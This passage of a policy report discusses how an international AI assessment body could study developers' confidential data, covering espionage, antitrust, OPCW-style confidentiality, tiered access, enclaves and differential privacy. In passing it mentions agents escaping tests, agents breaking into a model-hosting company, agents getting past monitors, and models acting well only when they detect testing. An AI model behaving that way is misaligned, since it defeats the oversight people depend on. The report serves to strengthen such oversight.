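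The motive for copying is strong. The Next Web reported that in September 2026, three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation. Distillation means training a model on a stronger model's outputs. The White House had already accused China of "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" of distillation, according to the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act One Pager* (2026) from Senator Schiff's office.

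These accusations count both for and against sharing. If a company can copy much of a model's ability by querying it, a spy on the UN Panel would add little to what rivals can already get from models on sale. A spy could add more for unreleased models, which outsiders can't query. Transcripts are also more useful for distillation than ordinary answers if they include the model's private reasoning, which some developers hide from customers partly to prevent copying. Tens of thousands of complete test runs shared for a safety assessment could therefore also help a rival train its own model.

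### Attacks on international bodies

On 13 April 2018, Dutch military intelligence stopped a team from the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service, that was targeting the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague. British and other Dutch intelligence officers helped, according to the Dutch Ministry of Defence's *Russian cyber operation disrupted*. DutchNews' *Russian attempt to hack chemical weapons watchdog in The Hague thwarted* (2018) reports that the team's four members were trying to get into the OPCW's wi-fi network and that the Netherlands expelled them.

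The timing suggests what the team was after. According to The Moscow Times' *Dutch Authorities Say They Disrupted Russian Attempt*, the OPCW was then identifying the substance used to poison a former Russian spy in England that March. Britain blamed Russia, which denied it. An AI body would likewise be most attractive to spies while it was investigating a powerful country's leading developer.

The OPCW was also lucky to have its host country's protection. The OPCW (2018) said it had noticed more cyber activity since early 2018 and taken precautions, but Dutch intelligence caught the men in a hotel next door. The UN Panel's 40 members live all over the world and meet mostly online, so no single host country can protect them in the same way.

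In July 2019, hackers entered a server at the UN's Vienna office and went on to break into more than 40 servers in Vienna and Geneva, according to Help Net Security's *UN hacked* (2020). They got in through a flaw in Microsoft's SharePoint software that the UN had not patched. Aamir's *Report reveals hackers infiltrated UN servers in Geneva and Vienna last year* puts the loss at an estimated 400 gigabytes of data.

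The hackers also reached servers at the UN human rights office, which holds sensitive information about abuses by governments. PBS's *Leaked report shows United Nations suffered sophisticated hack* described the operation as apparent espionage, but the attackers' identity and the full extent of the loss were unknown.

The UN's failure to disclose the breach should worry developers at least as much as the unpatched server. IT staff in Geneva seem to have noticed the breach about a month after it began, but the UN did not tell the public or most of its own staff, who learned of it in January 2020 when The New Humanitarian published details from a leaked internal report. According to DIGIT, a UN spokesperson said the offices had not disclosed it because they could not determine its "exact nature and scope".

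Not knowing the full scope of a breach is a poor reason to delay disclosing it. A developer whose logs were on the hacked server would need to change passwords and warn customers before the full scope was known. The International Committee of the Red Cross handled a breach well in January 2022, when it announced within days that hackers had reached data on more than 515,000 people.

Sharing a file creates a second place to steal it from. The file was already at some risk, because developers have been victims of theft too. To use invented numbers, if a developer had a 2% chance of losing a file in a given year, and a copy at the UN carried a separate 5% chance, the chance of at least one leak would be about 7%. Whatever the real numbers are, a second copy increases the total risk unless the developer deletes the first.

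### Could sharing break competition law?

Competing companies cannot legally agree to compete less. On 18 September 2026, four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI in a federal court in California. Stan (2026) explained in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* that the plaintiffs in *Buist v. Anthropic* allege the companies illegally agreed to slow improvements to their competing products. The plaintiffs want triple damages and a court order against the alleged agreement.

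The complaint relies on executives' public statements, with no leaked emails or secret minutes. On 12 September, Amodei published an essay calling for cooperation on slowing AI development. In it, he asked the government for "a narrow waiver" for certain safety conversations, and Altman later replied that OpenAI need not wait for one, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). The plaintiffs treat the request as proof that the companies knew the legal risk, and Altman's reply as proof that they went ahead anyway.

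These are only allegations, and they concern a pact between rivals. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs do not object to a company slowing down on its own. A developer that sends its incident logs to the UN Panel is not making an agreement with a competitor.

Sharing developer data could weaken competition if the information reaches rival developers. Suppose one developer learns from the Panel that its main rival can't release a new model before May. It might postpone its own launch or keep its prices high until then, leaving customers to wait longer or pay more. The Panel could avoid most of this harm by not collecting prices or release dates, since few questions about risk depend on them.

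For now, competition law probably does more harm by making developers cautious. Just Security quotes testimony by Chris Meserole, who runs the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group whose members include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Meserole said members had not discussed how to counter distillation because of antitrust concerns. The article was written by people whose institute advised on a bill to relax the law, so they have a stake in the argument, but developers have made the same complaint for years.

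The U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), a bill, would protect companies that exchange information in good faith about listed risks, such as weapons and loss of control. A company would have to prove that this was its purpose, and exchanging price information would stay illegal. Companies that wanted to jointly delay a model would have to notify the Justice Department first. The bill takes its definition of a protected party from a 2015 cybersecurity law that excludes foreign powers, so it is unclear whether an exchange through a UN body would qualify.

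Its prospects are uncertain. Gold (2026) reported in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* that senators had for a time secured a narrow antitrust exemption for AI companies in the annual defence bill. But the Trump administration has dismissed the companies' wish for a broad exemption as "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*.

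Most of the antitrust experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed an exemption but welcomed official guidance. One noted that industries have long set anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Guidance would reassure company lawyers a little, but it binds only the agencies that issue it. As Just Security pointed out, private plaintiffs could still sue, and the plaintiffs in *Buist* are private.

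### Would developers record less?

A company's lawyers may not want anyone to create safety records that could become evidence in court. According to *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues, 2025), four Meta employees told the US Congress that company lawyers had advised researchers not to gather sensitive data, including data about children who used virtual reality products, to avoid trouble with regulators. The employees also said Meta had deleted evidence of harm. Meta replied that any such deletions would have been to protect minors' privacy.

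Meta had no duty to send this research to an international panel. The ordinary fear of regulators was apparently enough of an incentive, and a duty to share would strengthen it.

AI developers need logs to find out why an agent failed, so they can't easily stop keeping them, but they could more easily stop searching them for misbehaviour. A company that searches hundreds of millions of transcripts, as Anthropic did, will probably have incidents to report, while a company that never looks can truthfully report none. Readers might then mistakenly put more trust in the company that never looked.

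But outside scrutiny can also improve a company's records. When Anthropic prepared material for METR, it found transcripts it had missed. This is one case at an unusually open company, but it is stronger than any evidence that scrutiny makes AI developers' records worse. Laws that specify what developers must record and search for would make it harder for them to benefit from not knowing.

### Who pays after a leak?

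A developer would struggle to get compensation from the UN, because a 1946 convention shields it from lawsuits. The convention also protects "experts on mission", such as the Panel's members. Nobody can sue them for what they say or do in the course of their mission, even after their terms end.

In the 1990s, several companies sued Param Cumaraswamy, a UN expert on the independence of judges, for a total of more than $100 million over his remarks about lawsuits in Malaysia. In 1999, the International Court of Justice advised that he was immune, and that national courts should normally accept the Secretary-General's view of whether an expert was acting on a mission.

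A Panel member who sold a secret to a competitor would presumably not be acting on a mission. The Secretary-General also must waive immunity where it would obstruct justice and a waiver would not harm the UN. But the head of the organisation that lost the data still has great influence over whether the case can go ahead.

With a contract, the developer could at least go to arbitration, but people who don't have one can end up without any compensation. UN peacekeepers brought cholera to Haiti in 2010, and nearly 10,000 people died. The UN rejected the victims' claims in 2013, and American courts dismissed their lawsuit because of the UN's immunity.

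A developer might be unable to prove that its secret leaked from the UN and not from its own office, because courts can't seize the UN's files. The developer could still sue a rival that used the secret, since the rival has no immunity, but an American developer might never collect damages from a company in China.

The European Commission offers better legal protection than the UN, because companies can sue it for damages in the EU's courts. In the 1970s, Stanley Adams secretly gave the Commission documents about his employer, the drug company Hoffmann-La Roche. The Commission passed on papers that let the company identify him, and Switzerland jailed him. In 1985, the EU's top court ordered the Commission to pay half of his losses. So a developer has some reason to trust the Commission with a file that it would not give the UN, although compensation can't make leaked data confidential again.

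### Do assessors need the most dangerous data?

Assessors can answer most questions about AI risk without model weights or raw conversations. An assessor who wants to know whether a model helps people make pathogens needs the test results and enough detail to judge the tests. Counts and some logs are enough to work out how often agents escape their tests. The weights can stay on the developer's computers even when an evaluator has to query the model directly.

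This reply deals well with the theft of weights and the exposure of users, but much less well with the other harms. A transcript can reveal a training method or a working cyberattack even if it contains no weights or users' names.

The reply also fails for some of the hardest questions. If a model behaves well only because it detects that it is being tested, an evaluator may need to study its inner workings, which requires nearly as much access as an employee has. Kalkar and colleagues noted that developers have reportedly limited evaluators' access to details of their models and set very short deadlines, making it hard to reach confident conclusions.

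Reviewers most need real conversations when they are checking what a safeguard missed. Suppose a filter flags 900 of a million conversations as possible requests for help with a weapon. The developer can safely share that total, but it does not include the dangerous conversations that the filter missed. If there were 10 of them, a reviewer who read 1,000 unflagged conversations at random would have about a 1% chance of finding at least one. To have a 95% chance, the reviewer would need to read about 260,000.

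Software could do most of that reading, but it would still have to search the real conversations, nearly all of which would belong to people who had done nothing wrong.

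## How can a body study secret data and still publish its findings?

A body can search real conversations or other secret files under rules that limit what its reviewers see, take away and publish. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) has worked under such rules since 1997. Its inspectors visit chemical plants whose owners have trade secrets to protect, and it must still report whether states are keeping their promise not to make chemical weapons.

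### The chemical weapons rules

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention's *Annex on the Protection of Confidential Information*, OPCW inspectors may ask only for the data they need, and they may not record anything they learn by accident that is unrelated to compliance. The OPCW's confidentiality policy (2017) sorts secret material into three levels by how much a leak could harm a state, a company or the treaty.

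| Level | What a leak could do | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Restricted | Some harm | Routine confidential letters between states and the OPCW |
| Protected | Substantial damage | Unpublished information about how a plant makes its products |
| Highly Protected | Serious damage | Process diagrams, samples, a list of customers and what each one bought |

Staff can also read a file only if they need it for their work. Each job has a written description that specifies which confidential information it requires, and a state gets at least 30 days' notice before a staff member gains access to secrets about it. Staff sign secrecy agreements that last until five years after they leave.

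The state that supplies information chooses its confidentiality level, and the OPCW can't lower that level without the state's written consent. If an inspector sees something sensitive that nobody has labelled, it counts as Highly Protected. The most sensitive papers can stay locked at the plant, where inspectors read them during the visit.

A supplier that chooses its own confidentiality labels will be tempted to choose the highest one. The OPCW's members limited this problem by denying states a veto over conclusions. A state may not use secrecy to conceal a violation or, after consultations, object to inspectors including information they consider relevant in their preliminary findings. Under the same rule, an AI developer could mark every transcript as highly protected but couldn't stop the body from reporting how many escape attempts the developer's monitor had missed.

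The remedies for a leak are weaker. The OPCW's director-general can punish the staff responsible and, in serious cases, lift their immunity from prosecution, but the treaty exempts the organisation itself from liability. A commission of 20 people, four from each of five world regions, hears disputes between a state and the OPCW. It tries mediation first and, if that fails, can only make recommendations. Two states in a dispute with each other may agree in advance to accept its decision as binding.

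Members of the Confidentiality Commission practise on invented cases, as Melono told them in *Opening Statement to the Twenty-Sixth Annual Meeting of the Confidentiality Commission* (2024). Companies can't bring cases to the commission, so AI developers would probably want better protection, such as insured compensation and their own right to arbitration.

### What the Douma leak showed

In May 2019 a website published an OPCW inspector's engineering assessment of two gas cylinders found in Douma, a Syrian town where a suspected chemical attack had killed dozens of people the year before. The inspector thought someone had probably placed the cylinders by hand. The OPCW's official report had found reasonable grounds to believe that someone had used a toxic chemical as a weapon.

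Outside investigators interviewed 29 people over about seven months. According to the OPCW's *Report of the Investigation into Possible Breaches of Confidentiality* (2020), the inspector had given university professors a USB drive containing Highly Protected files and misled them into thinking the OPCW had officially hired them. A second inspector had kept discussing secret details with staff after leaving. But the investigators couldn't prove that either inspector had sent the assessment to the website, and both inspectors refused to cooperate.

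The OPCW responded with compulsory training and a yearly statement from staff about their duties. These are reasonable steps, but the inspector had already signed a secrecy agreement. Blocking USB drives on computers would have been a more direct solution.

The OPCW described the assessment as a personal document based on incomplete evidence, while the inspectors' supporters called them whistleblowers. Much of the evidence was confidential, so outsiders had trouble judging who was right. An AI body should therefore let a reviewer who disagrees publish a dissent once it has passed the same check for secrets as the main report. The UN Panel especially needs this rule because it is supposed to document disagreement.

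### What binds the UN Panel now?

The UN's work should be open unless the information involved is confidential, according to *Information sensitivity, classification and handling* (2007), a bulletin from the Secretary-General. UN guidance defines information as "confidential" if its disclosure could reasonably be expected to damage the UN's work. The UN archives reserve the higher level, "strictly confidential", for information whose disclosure risks causing "exceptionally grave damage" to that work or impeding it.

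These definitions are a poor fit for AI developers' secrets, because a leaked training method could cost a developer billions of dollars without doing the UN exceptionally grave damage. The OPCW's classification levels, by contrast, count harm to a company as damage in its own right.

The UN Panel's 40 members also have a personal duty of discretion. Under UN regulations from 2002, experts on mission may not pass on unpublished information they learned through their position, or use it for private gain. The duty continues after they leave. But no published rule limits which members may read which files, or prevents a member who works for one developer from reading a rival's logs.

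The Panel could use job descriptions to limit who sees confidential data, as the OPCW does. Perhaps five reviewers without ties to developers would read the confidential files, and the other members would work from the reviewers' findings. A developer would then have to trust only those five people, whom it could check in advance, rather than all 40 members.

### Could AI copy aviation's confidential reports?

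In December 1974 an airliner hit a mountain near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, another airline's crew had narrowly missed the same mountain and warned their colleagues, but the warning never reached the crew that crashed. The American aviation regulator set up a reporting scheme the next year. Pilots were reluctant to confess mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences, so NASA took over the scheme in 1976.

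A pilot who reports to the Aviation Safety Reporting System writes their name and telephone number on a detachable strip. NASA's analysts may call for details. They then stamp the strip with the date and return it without keeping a copy. Before adding the report to a public database, they remove anything that could identify the people involved. NASA has received more than two million reports and says it has never exposed a reporter.

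The returned strip is also proof that the pilot reported. If the regulator later finds that the pilot broke a rule, it records the violation but normally waives the fine or suspension, provided the pilot sent the report within 10 days. The waiver doesn't cover deliberate violations, crimes or accidents, or pilots with another violation in the previous five years.

A developer would be harder to disguise than a pilot, because the United States has hundreds of thousands of pilots and the world has perhaps a dozen leading AI developers. Anyone who read the news in July 2026 could have identified OpenAI from an anonymous report about agents breaking into a company that hosts models. The scheme would work better for the developers' employees. For example, an engineer could report that a filter had been off for months, and the analysts could leave out the employer's name.

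The reports pilots send to NASA can't be used to calculate how often something goes wrong, because nobody knows how many events go unreported. An AI body would still need compulsory reports to count incidents.

### Who gets to see what?

Under tiered access, more sensitive data is open to fewer people under stricter conditions. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, recommended tiered disclosure after a workshop with 22 experts. Kalkar and colleagues worked out who would receive what from an independent evaluation:

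- The developer and the evaluators' overseer would get everything, and so would a regulator or court if the developer had to fix something.
- People settling a dispute would get the parts relevant to it.
- A business that uses the model would learn how it performs there, but not the developer's secrets.
- Policymakers and standards bodies would get anonymous results from many evaluations combined.
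- The public would get a short statement of what the evaluators tested, the result and its limits.

The UN Panel would presumably count as a policymaker in this scheme. It would learn about common failures but couldn't check a claim about a particular model unless it had the right to appoint a few reviewers to the top tier.

The developer should not decide who belongs in each tier. *External researcher access to closed foundation models* (Harrington and Vermeulen, 2024) looked at six developers and found that they controlled researchers' access, which let them favour work that matched their own priorities or was less of a commercial threat. The paper proposed that an independent intermediary run the access programme.

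The top tier would use a secure review environment, like the rooms that the US Census Bureau runs for economists. The economists swear to keep the data secret for life and can go to prison for up to five years if they break that oath. Officials check every table of results before it leaves the room. An international body can't imprison anyone, but a host country could pass a law with similar penalties.

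### Sending the question to the data

Reviewers can sometimes study data without seeing it by writing a program for the developer to run. OpenMined, a nonprofit that makes privacy software, tried this with the video site Dailymotion and the professional network LinkedIn. The trial was part of a project of the Christchurch Call, an international initiative against terrorist content online.

Outside researchers wrote their code using invented records with the same layout as the real ones. The company checked the code, ran it on the real records and released the answer. This let the researchers study the companies' recommendation algorithms without receiving any user's data. But a company could refuse a question, and researchers using this method cannot tell whether the company has loaded all the records.

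A larger trial on social media had a similar weakness. In 2020 Meta let outside academics study how Facebook and Instagram affected the US election. The academics registered their plans in advance, Meta's staff processed the data, and Meta had no veto over the findings. One experiment, with about 23,000 Facebook users, switched some of them to a feed in date order and found no significant effect on political polarisation over three months.

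In 2024 other researchers reported that, during the experiment, Meta had made emergency changes to its normal feed to reduce misinformation, so some of the comparison was with an unusual version of Facebook. Although the academics controlled what they published, Meta could still change the system they were studying. AI developers can change their models and filters just as easily, so an assessor should require a record of every change during a study.

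### Can software replace trust?

Evaluators also need to keep their test questions secret, because a developer that sees them can train its next model on the answers. A secure enclave, a sealed-off part of a computer chip, can protect both sides. It keeps data encrypted in memory and produces a signed record of which program ran. The developer loads the model, the evaluator loads the questions, and neither can read what the other loaded.

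OpenMined tested an enclave with Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute. They used GPT-2, an old model with public weights, as a stand-in for a secret one. The procedure worked, but today's leading models are far larger and run on many chips at once.

In October 2025 researchers showed that someone with physical access to a server could extract secret keys from Intel's and AMD's enclaves, using equipment that cost less than $1,000. A developer has physical access to its own servers, so a neutral data centre should run the enclave.

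Anthropic built a system called Clio to study usage data, and described it in December 2024. A Claude model summarises each conversation and leaves out personal details. Clio then groups similar conversations, drops groups with too few users, and checks the remaining descriptions for private information. In a million conversations, the largest category was web and mobile app development, at over 10%. Anthropic tested Clio on about 20,000 invented conversations with known topics, and Clio reconstructed the mix of topics with 94% accuracy.

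This was progress, since Harrington and Vermeulen had found only months earlier that developers shared nothing about usage trends. But the rule that protects users also hides rare behaviour. If ten people in a million ask for help with a weapon, they may never form a group large enough to appear. Outsiders also have to trust that Anthropic gave Clio a fair sample of conversations.

Cryptography can remove some of the need for trust. The developer first publishes a digital fingerprint of its model, which would change if anyone altered a single weight. It can then use a zero-knowledge proof to convince anyone that the model with that fingerprint produced a certain answer, without revealing the weights.

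In 2024 a method called zkLLM could produce such a proof for one run of a model with 13 billion parameters in just under 15 minutes. At that speed, a test of 10,000 questions, with one run each, would take about 104 days on one machine. The developer could save time by proving only a random sample of answers. But even then, a proof would not show that the test was any good, or that customers use the same model.

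### How totals give companies away

A body that publishes only totals can still reveal a secret. For example, if it reports that two developers had 12 incidents between them, the one that had 5 can work out that the other had 7.

If the body publishes only totals that combine data from at least five developers, a developer that had 5 of the 12 incidents in a five-developer total learns only that the other four had 7 between them. But the body can undo this protection by publishing overlapping totals. If it reports 12 incidents for all five developers and 9 for the four American ones, anyone can work out that the fifth had 3.

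A minimum number also does little to protect a developer that has nearly all the incidents. If one developer had 37 of the 40 incidents, a rival that had 2 would know that the other four developers had 38 between them. If the rival also knew which of the four ran by far the most agents, it could guess that developer's count quite accurately. Statistical agencies therefore often withhold a total when one company contributes most of it.

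Adding random noise gives a more precise guarantee. Under differential privacy, which the US Census Bureau used for the 2020 census, the body adds a random number to the total before publishing it. Readers then can't tell for sure whether any particular incident is in the data. A parameter, usually written ε (epsilon), sets how uncertain they are. If ε is 0.5, including one more incident can change the probability of any published result by a factor of at most e^0.5, or about 1.65.

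The random number usually comes from a Laplace distribution, which makes small numbers more likely than large ones. Its scale is the biggest change the body wants to hide, divided by ε. One incident changes the total by 1, so the scale is 1 ÷ 0.5 = 2. The standard deviation, a measure of the typical error, is the scale times √2, or about 2.8.

| What the noise hides | Biggest change in the total | Scale | Standard deviation | Where a true total of 12 lands 95% of the time |
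|---|---|---|---|---|
| One incident | 1 | 2 | 2.8 | 6 to 18 |
| A developer's whole count, up to 20 | 20 | 40 | 57 | −108 to 132 |

With the smaller amount of noise, the total is still useful, but a rival can subtract its own count to estimate the other developer's. The developer that had 5 incidents would estimate the other's count at 7, give or take about 3. With the larger amount, the rival learns almost nothing, but the total is also too noisy to be useful to anyone else.

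Noise works much better for usage statistics because the totals are bigger. Suppose a filter flags 900 conversations, and the body counts no more than 10 from any one user. To hide all of a user's conversations at the same ε, the body must add noise with a scale of 20 and a standard deviation of about 28, which is 3% of the total.

The body should draw the noise only once for each figure. If it published the same total every month for a year with fresh noise, a reader could average the 12 versions and cut the noise's standard deviation from 2.8 to 0.8.

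It may be best to name the developers involved in serious incidents. The number of incidents a company has had is rarely a trade secret, and governments have good reasons to compare companies. American accident investigators name the airline when a plane crashes. For near misses, the body could publish only anonymous totals, because developers might stop looking for near misses if the reports named them.

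### Who decides what to remove?

Technology companies are used to controlling what researchers publish about them. Bak-Coleman and colleagues noted that industry scientists generally sign extensive non-disclosure agreements and need approval to publish. An assessment body can't accept those terms.

The OPCW's rules on release are also too strict to copy. The OPCW normally needs a state's written consent, and often a vote by member states, before it can release that state's confidential information to outsiders. That suits an organisation that reports mainly to governments. An AI body that publishes for everyone should need the developer's consent to release a secret, but not to publish a conclusion based on it. For example, it could report that an agent got past the monitor in 30 of 40 attempts, without explaining how.

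Kalkar and colleagues would let a company dispute the findings and ask a separate expert panel to review them, but not suppress important ones. Any remaining disagreement would stay visible in the record.

Readers also need to know what they are missing. American agencies that release documents under the Freedom of Information Act normally have to show where they removed material, how much they removed and which legal exemption they relied on. An AI body should also state who asked for each cut and whether the missing material supports the conclusion. METR's disclosure that Anthropic had redacted most of its best evidence on research speed was useful because it told readers what kind of evidence was missing.

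It is a bigger problem when even the reviewers couldn't see all the evidence. Suppose a developer ran 20 safety tests and showed the reviewers 15, of which the model passed 12. The body could report a pass rate of 80%, but the rate across all 20 tests would be 60% if the model failed the five hidden tests and 85% if it passed them. The body should publish that range and the number of tests it couldn't see.

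Kalkar and colleagues propose making "insufficient evidence" a valid result, so that a developer can't improve its assessment by withholding files. A buyer or regulator could treat that result as a reason to wait.

### How can others check the findings?

A second team with access to secret data can repeat an analysis that outsiders can't. The Health Effects Institute's 2000 reanalysis of air pollution research is a good precedent. Harvard researchers had promised participants in one study that their records would stay confidential. When critics demanded the data, the researchers gave it to the institute's independent team instead of publishing it. The original study had found a death rate 26% higher in the most polluted of six American cities than in the least polluted. The new team put the difference at 28%.

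The OPCW sends any sample that leaves an inspection site to at least two laboratories for analysis. An AI body could give two teams the same transcripts and mix in 50 invented ones that contain known violations. If a team found 45 of the 50, readers could expect it to have missed about a tenth of the real violations too, provided the invented ones were about as hard to spot.

The teams should also decide what would count as a finding before they open the files. Bak-Coleman and colleagues compared the standards used in Meta's research. In an internal study of how the platform benefits users' well-being, Meta accepted results with a p-value below 0.1, meaning that a result at least as strong would occur less than 10% of the time if there were no real effect. In the election project, the researchers used a stricter standard for possible harms because they were testing many outcomes.

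In one result, the election project estimated a 2.6% reduction in votes for Donald Trump among people who left the platform. The p-value was 0.015, but correcting for multiple tests raised it to 0.076, so the researchers did not count the result as significant. It would have counted under the standard for benefits. The stricter standard is good practice, but applying it only to harms makes a product look safer than it is. Kalkar and colleagues propose that evaluators record their plan before testing, justify any later changes, and report exploratory results separately.

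Later checks are possible only if the data still exists. A body that deletes its own copy after a year, for security, should require the developer to keep the original for perhaps ten years. A later team could then confirm that the original hasn't changed by comparing it with the fingerprint the body took of it. But comparing fingerprints won't reveal a file that the developer never handed over, so reviewers should also compare the developer's records with those held by others, such as the logs of a company that the developer's agent attacked.

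### Which protection suits which data?

| Kind of data | Suitable protection | What the body could publish | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test results and transcripts | Tiered access, with full transcripts only in a secure review environment | Scores, failures and how good the tests were | The developer never ran the right test |
| Dangerous test questions | An enclave in a neutral data centre | Pass rates | Someone breaks into the hardware |
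| Model weights | They stay with the developer, which publishes a fingerprint | Which version the reviewers tested | Customers get a different version |
| Training methods and compute | A few reviewers read them on site | Ranges, or exact figures after a delay | A reviewer remembers a useful method |
| Serious incidents | Removal of technical secrets | Counts and causes for each named developer | The developer missed some |
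| Near misses | A confidential channel and a minimum number of contributors | Common causes and combined totals | Nobody knows how many go unreported |
| Performance of safeguards | Random samples and planted examples in a secure review environment | The estimated share of failures missed | The sample contains no rare failures |
| Users' conversations | Automatic summaries, a minimum group size and noise | Totals by topic | Rare but dangerous uses disappear |

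To protect training methods, the body could also bar reviewers who have read them from working for a rival developer for a year or two afterwards. It would have to pay the reviewers for that time, or few good engineers would take the job.
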